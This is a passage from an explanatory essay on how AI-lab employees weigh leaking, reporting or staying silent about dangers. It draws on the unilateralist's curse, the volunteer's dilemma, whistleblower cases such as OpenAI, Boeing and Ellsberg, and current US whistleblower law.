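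He argues more broadly that courts, markets, politics and universities often put people's biases to good use instead of requiring everyone to reason perfectly. A start-up founder is probably too optimistic, and the curse gives her good reason to expect to fail, but that doesn't mean society would be better off if she didn't try. This defence works less well for a leak. Investors who back a bad start-up mostly lose their own money, while an employee who wrongly releases model weights harms people who never agreed to the risk.

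Armstrong thinks the curse still matters in three exceptional cases, and his reasons apply to employees too. Societies prepare badly for rare disasters because memories of them fade. There is also little data, so people rely on models and reach very different conclusions, which in the terms used here means their errors are larger. If the typical error of the five engineers doubled, the chance that they would wrongly take an action worth −1 would rise from 58% to 84%. Armstrong's example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous. He says the scientists defended it by citing internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Such reviews are adequate for ordinary research but were not designed for a small chance of catastrophe.

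Armstrong thinks decision-makers bear more responsibility where regulation is weak. Governments in the 1920s were poor at catching pollution, so he thinks the designer of leaded petrol should have taken much more care. He also thinks a large company like Google shouldn't rely on its own first judgement about a new technology, because a popular product can reach so many people at once that governments may be unable to regulate it away afterwards. In his view, a small company needs to worry less, because others can still correct its mistakes.

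By the same reasoning, an employee can accept a lower estimate of the benefit when reporting a danger to a regulator, who can correct her, than when publishing a secret. Armstrong concludes that theory matters most where past experience is least useful. But to set a threshold for acting, an employee needs to know how many people could act and how large their errors tend to be, and without past experience she can only guess at both.

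## Pressures to stay silent and the case for lone action

Employees do have past experience of what happens to colleagues who speak out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose in 2024 between nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned and his freedom to criticise the company. He refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI, and the company backed down after press coverage. The unilateralist's curse model doesn't account for a choice like his, because its agents care only about the common good and lose nothing by acting. If real employees expect to lose a great deal, their fear might cancel the bias towards action, or even replace it with a bias towards silence.

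### Adding a personal cost

Let c be an employee's personal cost of acting, measured as the smallest public benefit for which she would accept it. She acts only if her estimate, V* + d, is above c. If everyone has the same cost, the chance that at least one of N people takes a harmful action becomes

P = 1 − F(c − V*)^N

Suppose an engineer would give up $1 million to bring about something worth +1. If leaking a file would certainly cost her $2 million in shares, c is 2. If the company has only an even chance of identifying her, c is about 1. The risk of prosecution or of never working in the field again adds to c in the same way. A perfect altruist would give her own loss almost no weight compared with an effect on millions of people, so her c would be close to zero and the original formula would still apply to her.

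The table shows how different losses to whoever acts affect the five engineers with the confidential file. The last column leaves out that loss and uses the same distribution of true values as before.

| Personal cost (c) | They take an action worth −1 | They take an action worth +1 | Average gain per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | over 99.9% | 0.21 |
| 1.13 | 8% | 95% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 58% | 0.26 |
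| 3 | 0.02% | 11% | 0.10 |

Some fear is useful here. A penalty of 1.13 has the same effect on five people who have never heard of the curse as the threshold that five careful people would choose for themselves. But if the penalty is above about 2.3, the group does worse than it would with no penalty. The penalty depends on what the company and the courts would do to the employee, which may have little to do with V*, so it deters useful acts as well as harmful ones. It deters harmful ones more strongly, because few people overestimate a bad action by enough to pass the higher threshold.

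The actual penalty for acting is unlikely to match the right correction, because the correction grows with the number of people who could act, while dismissal hurts about as much in a company of 5,000 as in a team of five. A penalty of 2 is too strong a deterrent when five people know a secret, since there is a 42% chance that none of them takes an action worth +1. The same penalty is too weak when 1,000 people know, since there is a 74% chance that at least one of them takes an action worth −1.

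An employee can also be too cautious by counting her reasons for restraint twice. If she requires an estimate of 1.13 to allow for the curse and another 2 to make up for her own losses, she will act only if her estimate is above 3.13. Her colleagues' fear should make her less cautious about the public effect, because frightened people would stay silent even if they thought the leak was good. If the other four would each lose 2 by leaking and she is willing to accept her own loss, the leak is worthwhile whenever her estimate is above about 0.36.

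### Who is least deterred

Some employees would personally lose less than others by acting, and those with the least to lose have the most influence on whether anyone acts. Suppose that 95 of 100 employees would each lose 3 by acting and the other five would lose nothing. The chance that somebody takes an action worth −1 is 58%, the same as if only those five had access.

An employee may be undeterred because she is unusually brave, but she may also have sold her shares, have another job waiting, or underestimate her chance of being caught. None of these makes her a better judge of whether a leak would do good. Underestimating the chance of being caught may even be a bad sign, since a person who is careless about risks to herself may be careless about risks to others. If the five undeterred people's errors were typically twice as large as their colleagues', the chance of the harmful action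 would rise to 84%.

Employees who risk little by acting can also have good judgement. A respected scientist can find another job more easily than a new graduate can, and she may understand the evidence better. Fear doesn't reliably select for good or bad judgement, so a company that relies on it has little control over who will eventually act.

### The volunteer's dilemma

When several people could act, each may hope that someone else will make the sacrifice. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. In his model, all N people know that the action is good. If anyone acts, each of them gains b, but only those who act lose c, which is smaller than b.

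A person who acts gets b − c for certain. If she waits, she gets b unless everyone else waits too. Call the chance that any one person waits q. In the equilibrium that treats everyone alike, acting and waiting must be equally attractive, which requires q^(N − 1) = c/b. The chance that all N people wait is q^N, or

(c/b)^(N/(N − 1))

| Cost as a share of benefit (c/b) | 2 people | 5 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
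|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 42% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 88% | 90% | 90% |

Someone who knew that only she could act would always act, because b is larger than c. If c/b is 0.5, each person acts half the time in a group of two and about 0.07% of the time in a group of 1,000.

Larger groups therefore act less often in Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma and more often in the unilateralist's curse. Under the curse, a new colleague doesn't change anyone else's chance of acting, so each extra person makes it more likely that someone will act. In the volunteer's dilemma, people become less willing to act when they have more colleagues to rely on, and this more than offsets the larger number of people who could act. The reversal comes from that reliance on others, not from personal cost alone. If the five engineers each face a cost of 2 and ignore one another,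 there is a 58% chance that at least one of them takes an action worth +1. With 100 such people, it is almost certain that someone does.

Diekmann's formula also depends on everyone having the same cost. Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and b, and people know only their own. Each person then acts if her cost is below a cutoff, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 25% for two people to 20% for five and 0.5% for 1,000. A large company probably contains somebody with little to lose. Waiting for a volunteer therefore better explains the company's silence when every possible volunteer faces a serious penalty, such as prison.

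Which model describes an employee depends on what she is unsure about. If she can't tell whether a leak would do good, the main danger is that she misjudges it, and the unilateralist's curse applies. If she is sure it would and wonders why nobody has leaked yet, she is in the volunteer's dilemma. That dilemma also requires her to believe that colleagues have the same evidence, because otherwise she has no reason to wait for one of them to act.

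Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, describe a case in which employees stayed silent without believing that others would speak up. Joshua Dean, who had reported manufacturing defects at a Boeing supplier, died in 2024. Ten Boeing employees then made their own concerns public. Each had seen hazards without knowing about the other whistleblowers. They couldn't have been waiting for one another, so fear, or doubt that anyone would listen, explains their earlier silence better than the volunteer's dilemma does.

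### Warnings inside OpenAI

Raising a concern with managers is usually less risky than leaking it, and some OpenAI staff did so for years. Five people told Reuters, in an investigation NDTV ran as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, that employees had complained about the company's security since before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They went to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and later showed it to some board members.

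OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme working. The sources also say that management responded, though late, when the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026. Five people can't show how often OpenAI ignored warnings, and those whose concerns it resolved have less reason to talk to a reporter. But several of the five describe the same weaknesses, and outside researchers broke into some of the company's systems in July 2026, so the warnings seem to have been about real problems.

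An ignored warning can make drastic action look better to everyone who gave it. If 50 people hear the same refusal and conclude that only publicity will work, all 50 may be making the same mistake, because managers can have good reasons that they don't explain. A concern can also be justified even though publishing the evidence would do harm. In this case, a detailed public account of a lab's security weaknesses would help the spies the employees were worried about.

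Some of those who spoke up later lost their jobs. According to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him after he raised security concerns with the board, which the company denied. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. It also disputes that safety concerns were the reason for its three dismissals in October 2026.

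Employees usually can't establish why the company fired a colleague, but they decide whether to speak based on what they believe the reason was. Even a dismissal for genuine misconduct can raise other employees' c if they suspect retaliation. Wilson and colleagues quote an AI employee who expected official reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal. Retaliation of that kind would be even harder to prove.

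### What the law protects

As of early November 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower law written for AI employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal civil servants who report public dangers, and private-sector laws mostly cover particular industries or kinds of wrongdoing. Wilson and colleagues point out that aviation, nuclear, mining and food workers each have their own law. Courts in many states forbid firing someone for disclosures in the public interest, but they have required the employee to identify a law the employer broke. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous may not be able to, because building a dangerous model isn't generally illegal.

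Some employees have tried to raise their concerns under financial law. In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements discouraged people from reporting to the authorities. They argued that breaking safety promises misleads investors. Wilson and colleagues note that, by this reasoning, an employee would have no protection if her company had never promised to be safe.

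California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some safety disclosures. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The law may therefore not protect an employee who is right about a danger if she is too junior or the danger is too small.

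Senator Chuck Grassley's federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe there is a serious danger, even if no law has been broken. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill dates from May 2025 and was still pending on 5 November 2026, after Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. He and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

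A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could replace state safety laws, including California's, with federal rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September the bill's sponsor hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package might reach a vote in December. An employee deciding whether to report something therefore can't be sure which law will apply by the time her employer responds.

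These laws would reduce the personal risk of reporting but not of leaking. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a whistleblower can show trade secrets to a lawyer or a government official in confidence, but not to the press or a competitor. That difference matters because an official can refuse to publish. Suppose the five engineers can report to a regulator, as in the earlier example, and each would suffer a personal loss of 2 for doing so. A disclosure worth +1 then becomes public 49% of the time, and one worth −1 becomes public 0.1% of the time. If legal protection removed the personal loss, the figures would be 84% and 9%. In this example, protection raises the chance that a harmful disclosure becomes public by about 9 percentage points, but it raises the chance for a useful one by about 35.

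No statute fully protects whistleblowers. The government took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint from John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. Another three years passed before he gave his deposition, and he died before completing it. An AI lab employee might win her case long after the model she warned about had become obsolete. Employees who lack a trusted channel can also feel pushed towards the press. Wilson and colleagues quote an employee who said in an anonymous survey that journalists might be the most effective choice for urgent concerns, but who would have preferred a more structured route.

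### What the historical record shows

If employees already face this much pressure to stay silent, a rule that they should hold back further could do harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history gives their principle of conformity little support. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whom contemporaries opposed and institutions tried to suppress. Bostrom and colleagues call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the sun.

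The LessWrong essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It argues that conformity, loyalty and punishment already hold back most people who might do something similar, and that finding a better way of doing things is hard enough without another reason to defer. It says that where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and well-meaning individuals are at most a small part of the problem.

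These examples show that defying authority can be right, but most of them don't test the model. It concerns people who have similar aims, differ in their estimates of an action's value, and each have the power to take that action once. Tubman and the slaveholders she defied didn't have similar aims. Each person she or Schindler rescued was a separate gain, whoever else was rescuing people. Other doctors could try Semmelweis's advice and stop if it failed. Histories of heroes also rarely record how many others could have done the same thing and decided against it.

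Selective memory could also make lone action look better than it is. Suppose that 100 lone acts did good and 100 did harm, and that people remember all the successes but only ten of the failures. Then 91% of the remembered cases would be successes. The bias can also run the other way, since people rarely remember a disaster that someone quietly prevented. Without a count of the forgotten cases, we can't tell from the remembered ones whether lone action has helped on balance.

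Bostrom and colleagues give two explanations for how lone action could have been good for humanity even though the curse is real, and they lead to different advice. The first is that other forces made people too deferential, and the curse pushed them back towards the right amount of lone action. If those forces still operate, removing only the curse would make matters worse. The second is luck. Centuries of lone initiatives may amount to one large bet on science and innovation that happened to pay off, which wouldn't show that the odds were good.

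The evidence of dismissals and lost shares supports the first explanation, at least for public criticism by lab employees. That explanation is less convincing for secrets that thousands of people know, because somebody is likely to act despite severe personal consequences. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that science now rewards independence much more than it did in Galileo's time. Something similar may be happening at labs, where public warnings by departing staff have recently won attention and praise.

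The risk of irreversible harm is a stronger reply to the argument from history. If 99 lone acts each produce a gain of 1 and the next causes a loss of 1,000, the first 99 will look like a perfect record. A commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that past inventors mostly just made technologies arrive sooner, because somebody else would soon have invented them, whereas a new technology could now decide humanity's whole future. Another replies that people in every age could have claimed theirs was exceptional. Whoever is right, the risk of irreversible harm counts most against releasing model weights, which nobody can recall, and much less against reporting a concealed danger to someone who can check the report.

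### Ellsberg and powerful groups

Daniel Ellsberg's 1971 leak is a harder case for the principle because many people could have done what he did. The Pentagon Papers were a secret government history of the Vietnam War, and Bostrom and colleagues presume that most others with the clearance to read them thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people, he would have had to conclude that the papers should stay secret. The American public and opponents of the war abroad might have voted differently, but they had no access to the papers.

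His colleagues' restraint may have been poor evidence of what was good for the public. One commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that most of those who kept quiet had taken part in what the papers revealed. Suppose a leak is worth +1 to the public, but 100 officials each value it 2 points lower than they otherwise would because it would embarrass them. Their individual judgments vary, so on average 16 would still favour the leak, but a majority would almost always reject it despite its benefit to the public.

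Bostrom and colleagues point out more generally that deference within a group helps its members work together, which is bad for everyone else if the group is already powerful and has bad aims. In their example, mafia bosses could keep their cartel alive by following the principle of conformity. At a lab, staff who always defer to one another could help executives hide a danger from the public. This is a good reason to involve outsiders in the decision, but a weaker reason to let the most confident insider decide alone, because she may misjudge what outsiders need as badly as her colleagues do.

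### Searching and deciding

Conformity can also stop a group from finding things out. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) imagines eight searchers looking for a prize hidden in one of 16 boxes. Each searcher gets a private clue that names the right box 20% of the time, and each may open one box. Somebody finds the prize 83% of the time if they all follow their own clues, but only 38% of the time if they pool the clues and all open the box with the most support. The shared answer is more accurate than any single clue, but the group opens one box instead of about six.

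Even if just one searcher abandons her clue for the group's favourite box, the chance of success falls by about four percentage points, because somebody else was already going to open that box. The group does best when it pools its clues and sends each person to a different box, which succeeds 86% of the time.

This example favours independence because the group needs only one success and a wrong box does no harm. A single mistaken leak, however, can cause the full harm. When everyone follows a private clue, the group opens about 5.3 wrong boxes on average, compared with 0.6 under consensus. If each wrong box did harm worth more than about a tenth of the prize, consensus would be the better policy.

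Independence also helps less when people get their clues from the same place. If each searcher has a 95% chance of copying one common clue, following private clues finds the prize only 26% of the time. Nakajima also shows that the disadvantage of consensus disappears when evidence is plentiful enough.

Much of an employee's work on safety resembles the search for the prize. Ten people looking for flaws in a model should try different ideas, and a colleague who doubts the accepted view of a test result may find what everyone else missed. Publishing the result is different, because a mistake there harms other people. A commenter on the LessWrong essay puts the distinction as "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." An employee can follow that advice only if her company lets her voice unpopular conclusions, so this answer to the case for lone action is much weaker at a lab that punishes internal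 dissent.

### Who should have a say

Acting multilaterally requires deciding whose views count. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among the people able to take the action, partly because this group is often easy to identify. It is harder to identify at a lab, where the number of people able to leak a secret could be uncertain by a factor of ten. These people have the evidence, but Ellsberg's case suggests they may also have the most to hide.

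Extending the vote to all staff would bring in people who had no part in the decisions a leak would expose. But they would still have shares or salaries that depend on the company, and most would know less about the evidence. Showing the evidence to 5,000 employees so they could vote would also make a leak much more likely.

People outside the company have the best claim to a say when they would bear the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of three people who can each take an action that would affect millions. Two of the three support it, but almost everyone affected opposes it. It would be odd to let the two prevail. But outsiders can't vote on whether to reveal a secret without first being told what it is.

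In a note, Bostrom and colleagues suggest a way around this problem for an imagined vote. The employee imagines that the affected people know the secret, then asks whether they would want it released in the real world, where it is still unknown. If a document described how to make a dangerous weapon, people who understood it would probably vote to keep it from everyone else. If the document showed that a company had hidden a danger from its customers, they would probably vote to publish it. The larger electorate can therefore support someone like Ellsberg without supporting every leaker.

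Insiders who have read the document can better predict what releasing it would cause, but the outsiders affected have the stronger claim to decide whether they want that outcome. Ellsberg could have taken his colleagues' factual warnings seriously without accepting their view of how much the public was entitled to know.

Some people who are able to act might lose their vote because they would ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries deciding whether to cool the planet, one of which wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Counting its vote seems unfair, because it would help decide whether the others must hold back without being willing to hold back itself. An employee who has already decided to leak has the same weak claim to be consulted.

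An employee who imagines how others would vote on her plan can easily bias the result, even by accident. If she expects her colleagues to say no, she can imagine asking the public instead, and if she expects the public to say no, she can decide that only experts understand the issue. She would be less likely to deceive herself if she chose the voters before guessing their answer, but the answer would still be her own guess. If she reports to a public official who can read the evidence in confidence, the decision passes to someone who is at least supposed to act for the people affected. This is a real alternative to lone action only if the official is competent and independent of the company, and the employee can bear the consequences of reporting.
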